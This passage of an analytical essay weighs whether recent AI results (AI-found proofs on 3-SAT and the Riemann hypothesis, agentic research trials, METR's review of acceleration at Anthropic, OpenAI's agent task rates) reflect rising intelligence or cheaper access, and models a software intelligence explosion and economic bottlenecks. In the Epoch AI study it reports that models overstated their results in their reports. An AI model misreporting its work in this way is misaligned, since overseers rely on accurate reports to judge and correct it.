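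Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's model found its proof on the same day. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes the two proofs as nearly identical. People had posed the problem, and according to GeekWeek, three researchers spent ten days making OpenAI's version readable.

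The coincidence gives the access account some support, since two models trained on much the same literature may have found an idea that earlier work had nearly reached. Researchers also posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But models of similar strength could also have become able to solve the problem at about the same time, and a proof that is easy to simplify can still be hard to find.

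Experts had missed the refutation for 27 years, partly because many of them were building on the hypothesis instead of trying to disprove it. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that one researcher, Daniel Lokshtanov, thought the refutation could affect about 50 of his own papers. But Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and had good reason to refute it. A client who wanted a refutation would probably have hired him and still not have got one.

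### The Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion prime numbers among the first trillion whole numbers, and it is off by only 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which for a trillion is a million. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026 after about six weeks of work.

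They built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement for a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, meaning that a function touches zero several times over at the same point. Mathematicians detect multiplicity with derivatives, a calculus tool with no direct counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. The chain's length is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to control. Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

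Accounts differ on who found the chain. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the lifts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

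The proof is weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone than the 3-SAT algorithm is, because Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since university and knew where to start. But it is the clearest case on the question of price. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof since 2000, and many of the best mathematicians would have worked on it for nothing. As recently as October, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that humans and AI together might solve the problem by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

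### Whether a cheap search explains the proofs

Someone who holds the access account can reply that these results came from vast, cheap searches through known techniques, with a computer checking the answers. On this view, people could have done the same if they had been as patient and had read as much.

Some of the proofs do look like this. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem an AI system had solved wrote that the proof seemed to have "powered through" complications that would have made most people look for something simpler. Alpöge's proof was originally 17.4 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. Claude later cut it to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi. For an earlier result about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing.

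But the October results didn't need a search on that scale. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and solved 372, using about three hours of heavy computing for each one solved. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per solution. In three hours, a program testing a thousand combinations a second would cover only about one in 760,000 of the ways to choose five ideas from a thousand, so the model must have been good at selecting which combinations to try.

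The proof checker Lean can't have supplied that sense, because it doesn't generate ideas such as a new code. Not every result in the release came with a Lean proof, either. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and patched 14 others, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

A better version of the reply is that the search happened earlier, during training, when the model made an enormous number of attempts at other problems. This may well be true, but mathematicians also learn which approaches are promising by spending years on ones that fail, and we count the resulting intuition as part of their intelligence.

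The phrase "known techniques" is also flexible. Theta lifts existed before November, and the new code for unique games is related to an older one. If anything made from existing parts counts as known, the reply covers the new code, but it also covers the code that Minzer's team built for their weaker theorem, which nobody would call a cheaper version of known work. In a 2016 paper, Henry Yuen proved part of a result in quantum computing and left the rest open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that OpenAI's proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and gets past the limits of its strategy. A talented student would have done the same. GPT-5.5 had made little progress on the problem a month earlier, which suggests that access to the 2016 paper wasn't enough.

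The search explanation works quite well for the unit distance result and poorly for unique games. It is right that the machines lacked something, since people chose the questions. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind it, which is often worth more than the solution. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer for that reason.

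### Old attacks at a lower price

Computer crime seems to fit the access account much better. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

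A criminal could already have bought these attacks from a skilled hacker, so they fail the novelty test. But they only show how attackers use the models, which may be less than the models can do. Someone who can get in through an unpatched server doesn't need an original method. Defenders may also overlook a new kind of attack because they don't know what to look for. The finding shows that an access effect can do serious harm on its own, but not whether better models could invent new attacks.

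### Research without an answer key

Mathematicians usually know what a solution to a famous problem would look like, but in much other research people have to decide what to test, what would count as an answer and when to give up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

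The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A shortage of ideas wasn't the main problem, since one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark for the work itself, and the agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own. But they abandoned those directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also stopped after spending less than half of their budgets ($1,130 and $1,235), according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

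Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't explain them. The authors had produced better answers, and a client could have bought those from them.

A much larger project had similar results. Over 12 weeks in 2026, nearly a thousand agents produced 936 studies, mostly about AI, within broad themes people had chosen. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with similar human papers without knowing which were which. The agents' studies scored higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10, compared with 7.00 for the human papers) and slightly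 lower for novelty (7.05, compared with 7.45).

The gap in novelty looks much larger by another measure. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The agents mostly made small variations on existing benchmarks. The agents' lead in rigour is also less certain than it looks, because judges who read only the text missed errors in the code.

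Models don't always succeed when a computer can score the result. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Success is easy to measure because a better method produces a better model. Even so, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

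The amount of computation needed to check an idea probably matters here. A computer can test a step in a proof with very little computation, but testing a training method means training a model, so an agent can make only a limited number of bad guesses. The newer models' results also show that knowing about a method isn't enough to make it work, which is a problem for any account in which a researcher mainly needs access to the idea.

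### Rare successes and dependable work

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and obscure its worst. Mistakes in seeing images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The researchers drew the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so models would probably do better on randomly chosen easy questions.

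OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the open problems it tried, but the October release was still one of the biggest events in the history of mathematics. A 90% failure rate does little harm when someone can identify the successes and discard the rest. Mistakes matter more in open-ended research, where they can affect later work before anyone catches them. In a six-day research project, the agent makes many decisions that nobody checks, and one bad early decision, such as dropping a good idea after a poor test, can waste everything that follows.

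This difference is a problem for the version of the intelligence account in which one general ability is rising, because we would expect a system that can invent a new code to notice when an experiment is badly designed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kirgis and colleagues tested an older model than the one behind the October proofs. A fairer test would give the newer model an unpublished research question. If it also failed, the evidence would favour the view that AI has separate abilities, which improve where developers can train them. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and nobody has an easy way to grade judgement about research.

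The access account explains the weakness in open-ended work fairly well. Published papers record what succeeded, and researchers seldom write down how they decided to drop a project, so models have little of that skill to retrieve. But the written record of unique games didn't contain the new code either, so a model there went beyond both that record and what experts had achieved in years of work. People who hold the access account can treat the proof as an exception confined to problems with easy, reliable checks, but they then have to accept that machines can make discoveries wherever people manage to build such checks.

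## Forecasts that AI research will speed itself up

AI research is one of the fields where a computer can often check a result, so machines that make discoveries there may end up improving themselves. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps getting faster because AI improves AI software, with no increase in hardware. Software here includes the model's design, the training method, the data and the programs that run around the model.

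Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a future AI system that can do everything a remote employee of an AI company does. Forethought expects that a company with this system could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Research would speed up at once, but an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising after the initial jump.

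### When the loop keeps accelerating

Better software lets the same chips do more research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. The number *r* measures how these two effects compare. Each time cumulative research effort, *C*, doubles, software efficiency (the amount of work a given set of chips can do) doubles *r* times. If *r* is 2, doubling *C* makes software four times as efficient, while if *r* is 0.5, *C* has to quadruple before efficiency doubles.

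Suppose efficiency and *C* both start at 1, so that efficiency equals *C*^*r*. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, the amount of research done per unit of time is proportional to efficiency. *C* therefore grows at the rate

d*C*/d*t* = *C*^*r*

The time for each doubling of *C* follows from this formula.

| *r* | *C* from 1 to 2 | *C* from 2 to 4 | *C* from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
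| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |

The second doubling always takes twice as much research as the first. With *r* = 2, the researchers are by then working four times as fast, so the second doubling takes half as long as the first. With *r* = 0.5, they are working 1.41 times as fast, so it takes 1.41 times as long. With *r* = 1, they are working twice as fast, and every doubling takes the same time.

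An explosion therefore requires *r* to be above 1. At exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, so each doubling takes the same time. Below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With *r* = 0.5, for example, efficiency rises by the same amount in each unit of time. Growth at *r* = 2 can't continue as the formula describes, because the doubling times add up to 1 and efficiency would then be infinite. Something would have to stop it earlier, such as a limit on how efficient software can be.

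### Cheaper researchers and better ones

All of this can happen without any AI system becoming smarter. Doubling efficiency could simply mean that a company runs two copies of an automated researcher for the price of one. Someone who thinks AI progress is mainly a fall in costs could therefore expect an explosion, as long as the automated researcher can already do every necessary task.

Smarter systems would add two things. The first is new abilities, which efficiency measures mostly leave out. Forethought, which, like Tadepalli, separates capability from efficiency, thinks capability gains may have mattered more so far, since most of AI's growing economic importance came from them. Such gains are hard to quantify. For example, ChatGPT was much better at useful conversation than the GPT-3.5 model it came from, but there is no obvious way to measure the improvement.

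The other is better judgment about what to test. Suppose a company has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month, and one in a hundred leads to an improvement, so it gets ten improvements a month. If it runs ten times as many copies of the same researcher, they share the same 1,000 experiments, so the extra copies help only to the extent that they come up with better experiments. A researcher whose ideas work twice as often would get twenty improvements from the same chips. The difference between cheaper and smarter AI therefore matters most when the number of experiments a company can run limits its progress.

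### Estimating *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* from history. Davidson gives the common method:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of the inputs to AI research

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between about eight months for training and about four months for the cost of running a model. At two doublings a year, *r* would be 2 if research inputs doubled every year and 1 if they quadrupled. Forethought used the number of human researchers in the field as a stand-in for research effort and found that efficiency had probably grown faster than that number, which puts *r* above 1.

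The result may not carry over to whatever kind of AI comes next. Forethought cites a study of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the algorithm families gained almost no efficiency on very large problems over several decades. About a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. Language models have so far been among the fast cases.

Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which grew at the same time. If some of the progress came from the extra computing, the calculation attributes that progress to researchers, and *r* is too high for a future in which only the number of researchers grows.

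The writer Ramez Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, reaches a much lower estimate, calculating that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and to surpass human performance in areas such as formal mathematics, where machines can generate and check unlimited practice problems. The two estimates are so far apart that we can't tell from historical data whether the loop's strength is above or below 1, the level it needs to sustain itself.

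### Why experiments might hold research back

The objection about computing is easiest to see in its most extreme form. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the effective input to better algorithms is computing power for experiments. In their model, algorithmic efficiency *A* improves at a rate proportional to

*A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

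where *E* is the computing used for experiments, β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ captures how much extra experiments help. Researchers don't appear in the formula. A company could hire a million automated ones, and *A* would improve no faster. After a while, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E* does, so with a fixed set of chips its growth rate falls towards zero.

This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they call it contestable. Their forecasts therefore describe what happens if computing is the bottleneck, but are not evidence that it is.

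Under the assumption, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing for research and training. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its computing will grow more slowly after about 2028. On that path, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. It would reach the same horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

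Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model. It predicts that within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models of different sizes use the same methods, the time horizon rises with training compute along the same slope on a logarithmic scale. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after accounting for family and benchmark. They consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive, partly because other models of progress predict the same pattern.

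An appendix to their paper adds human labour to the formula. Research input becomes *E*^(1−α) × *L*^α, where *L* is labour and α is its weight. If AI supplies the labour and the chips stay fixed, progress accelerates only when α × *r* is above 1. With equal weights for labour and experiments, *r* would have to be above 2, twice the usual threshold. If *r* were between 1 and 2, progress would then slow down, although the simple version of the argument implies an explosion.

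Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a new method lets a small model learn as much from half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many tests of that kind. If the computing needed for every experiment fell as fast as the software improved, the threshold would go back to 1. This argument is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only in a very large training run, since a company without new chips can do few of those.

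Training each new generation of AI could take months, which creates a similar problem. Forethought points out that more efficient methods can shorten the training. But a company that uses a gain in efficiency to finish sooner can't also use it to train a better model. It could split the gain between the two, which would slow the loop but not necessarily stop it.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

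If some methods save much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, part of the measured progress came from making the runs larger. That source of progress would mostly disappear in a software intelligence explosion, because the amount of computing power would stay roughly constant. Estimates of *r* based on past progress would then be too high.

Davidson illustrates the size of the error with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain may depend on the larger run. A fairer comparison would use the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that result, the gain at a fixed scale is only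 2.5-fold.

The correction matters more when *r* is close to 1. If the inputs to research doubled that year, the correction lowers *r* from about 1.7 to 1.3, and the formula still predicts an explosion. If the inputs tripled, it lowers *r* from 1.1 to 0.8, and the formula no longer predicts one.

Davidson still thinks the effect is probably small in practice, based on a guess that companies measure their progress every few months. If companies published the comparison at a fixed scale, as Davidson asks, a measurement could replace that guess.

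### Whether the trend is bending upwards

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to look for acceleration. In its formula, ability rises with the logarithm of computing power, so the index rises in a straight line if software efficiency grows exponentially. A loop with *r* above 1 would make the line keep bending upwards. A single large advance would also make the line steeper, but the line would then be straight again.

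In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to the data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper without limit, and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. It found a speedup on three of four measures. The speedup came with reasoning models, so it looks more like one large advance than AI research speeding itself up, although the two are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data.

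Companies' internal figures suggest somewhat faster progress since then. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. The difference is small, and the two versions may not be directly comparable.

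Anthropic's version of the index has accelerated much more than Epoch AI's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of why the two differ. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's. Todd pays most attention to Anthropic's version because agentic programming seems more important for starting a feedback loop. That makes sense for forecasting, but it also means the acceleration is clearest in the skills Anthropic has concentrated on.

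### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most detailed outside evidence on AI speeding up its own development. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, Anthropic shared information including figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones, and interviews with staff.

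Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and they were less sure how it applied to broader, vaguer work.

Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate.

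Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could explain this result as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Including them also raised the estimated speedup to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

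METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress can't double its pace unless computing also grows faster. The model could still hold if Anthropic's computing for experiments grew faster than before, which METR's statement about training does not rule out.

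It is less certain how much of the change came from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning around then.

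Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is different from a company's progress. The difference can be large. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes only about twice as fast.

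Anthropic's count of code has a similar problem. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argued in a July note for METR that, on standard economic assumptions, even that figure implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' output.

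We can't infer *r* from a doubling of the pace alone. While *r* stays constant, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as cumulative research effort. If AI made Anthropic's cumulative effort grow twice as fast, progress would also be twice as fast, whether *r* was 0.5 or 2. The pace would depend on the value of *r* later, after AI had taken over the research and computing power had stopped growing. To estimate *r* from Anthropic's experience, we would need to know how much effective research effort AI had added, and neither lines of code nor employees' impressions measure that well.

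METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw a significant risk that the acceleration would increase. But it was not confident in that assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. It also said it might have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thought, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated the models' effect on real work.

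Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

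The study is still much better evidence than a company's description of itself, and it changed some informed people's views a lot. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's result is fairly convincing evidence that AI can speed up research, but much weaker evidence that research without people would keep accelerating.

### Which research tasks OpenAI's agents can finish

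OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures what share of research tasks agents complete on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for the shorter tasks.

Success rates varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, 29% of those that involved building the environments used to train and test models, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. For AI to improve AI without people, agents would need to do all of these tasks.

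Part of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks people delegate, as OpenAI warned in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring goes from a quarter of the delegated work to three quarters, and serving makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from about 39% to 66% even though the agents haven't improved. A change in tasks could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

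In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predicted. It also grew more slowly than in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI soon begins to improve itself at a runaway pace. Benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade, and Naam thinks this leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work. This is a strong objection to dates that come from extending a benchmark trend, but a weaker objection to the explosion itself, which depends on the value of *r* once AI can do the research, not on how soon that happens.

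By October, OpenAI's researchers were running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. This spending shows they found the agents useful, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that people often had to supervise the agents closely, because work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

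A survey asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Their willingness to give up a larger share of headcount is mild evidence that computing limits research more than labour does, though answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what a company would do. OpenAI also expected computing to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks eased, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), Help Net Security's account of the company's previous report.

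According to the earlier report, agents rarely did the high-level planning. By November there were signs that this was changing in pretraining. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights, and another said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

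Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. METR, by contrast, estimates that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speedup. Both claims could be right, because they concern different measures at different companies.

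Pachocki nevertheless thinks that AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Pachocki reasons by analogy with OpenAI's results in mathematics, and notes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If many such ideas remain, smarter models could find them without waiting for cheaper labour, but someone would still have to test each idea by training a model.

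## Forecasts from falling costs and remaining bottlenecks

A software intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside AI companies, on chips they already own, and the rest of the economy might or might not speed up too. The access account is compatible with two very different forecasts of economic growth, neither of which requires AI to be smarter than the people it works with. One is that growth will stay gradual, because useful work also takes energy, hardware, experiments and institutional cooperation, which cheap AI doesn't supply. The other is that growth will explode, because software workers that cost less than human wages can be copied in bulk.

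### The slowest part of the work

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up all of it except a 20-day safety test. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times as fast as before. Another tenfold improvement brings it down to 20.8 days, or 4.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of testing, so the total speedup can never exceed fivefold. If a share *b* of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes *s* times as fast, then

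overall speed = 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*)

which approaches 1/*b* as *s* grows.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They build on William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones take up more of it. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". In the example, the test's share of the project likewise rises from 20% to 71% after the first tenfold speedup and 96% after the second.

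The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the argument to research too, as Tadepalli did with ten tasks. It also cites empirical evidence for the mechanism from Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in historical US data that uneven innovation across industries had slowed overall productivity growth.

The fivefold limit is softer than it looks, though. It assumes that people need the fast and slow parts in fixed proportions, when they can often use more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce. A company might run thousands of cheap simulations and need fewer physical tests, for example. Economists measure how easily people can make such swaps with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of something raises its relative use by about 5%. In a standard model where workers can move freely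 to the tasks that machines can't do, and machines do unlimited amounts of everything else, output can rise by at most a factor of

(1/*b*)^(1/(1 − σ))

With *b* = 20%, the limit is 5-fold if no swaps are possible and 25-fold at σ = 0.5. Once σ reaches 1, there is no limit.

The share *b* can also shrink. If AI learns to do half of the remaining 20%, the basic limit doubles from 5-fold to 10-fold, and halving the remainder again raises it to 20-fold. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. Even a fivefold rise in output would be dramatic if it came quickly. Over 20 years, it would mean growth of 8.4% a year. The bottleneck argument supports a forecast of modest growth only if the hard part of the work is large or will shrink slowly.

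### Gradual growth

Charles Jones makes the second assumption. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computers can invert matrices (a routine calculation on tables of numbers) at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such steps weak links and thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Weak links may not delay AI's dangers in the same way, because breaking a single link can do a lot of damage. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones accepts that AI capabilities have grown very fast and will keep doing so, which means the forecast of modest growth applies only to the economy.

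Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use US data to estimate what automation has contributed in the past. Within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. The main benefit of automating a task is therefore that machines, which improve quickly, replace people, who improve slowly. At 3 points a year, the difference grows to more than fourfold over 50 years but is barely noticeable in the first few.

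*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that an early draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper had output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. A 4% gain over 14 years is less than 0.3% a year. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary. A forecast based on past automation will be too low if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

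Vinding expects technology to keep progressing roughly along existing trends, with growth rates slowly declining. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% a year in the 2010s, even though computers came to outperform people at more and more tasks in between. The economy has doubled about three times since 1960. Before then, as far back as estimates go, growth was always faster after three doublings than before them.

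Energy is one of Vinding's bottlenecks. Economic output and energy use have grown closely together, and many types of equipment that produce, carry or use energy, such as electric motors, pumps and power lines, are already about 90% efficient. Better software can't make them much more efficient, so a much larger economy would need many more of them. Vinding estimates a less than 20% chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year.

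Slower population growth may also help explain the slowdown since the 1960s. If new ideas come from people, fewer additional people means fewer additional ideas. AI could reverse that by supplying researchers that a company can buy. Vinding replies that population is only part of the explanation, because some of the great innovations of the past century, such as communication at the speed of light, can't be repeated. Vinding considers each of these trends weak evidence on its own and relies on them in combination.

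François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, doubts an explosion for a different reason. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, and argues that this efficiency has an upper bound. This could work as it does in a guessing game, where identifying one of a million equally likely words takes about 20 yes-or-no questions on average, however clever the questioner is. If a person needs 25, a perfect machine would need only a fifth fewer. Chollet accepts that machines have other advantages, including speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of these from tools.

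That would count strongly against the intelligence account if people were already close to the bound, but nobody knows whether they are for tasks like inventing a proof. The bound wouldn't rule out explosive growth, because a limit on how well one machine can learn doesn't limit how many machines someone can run.

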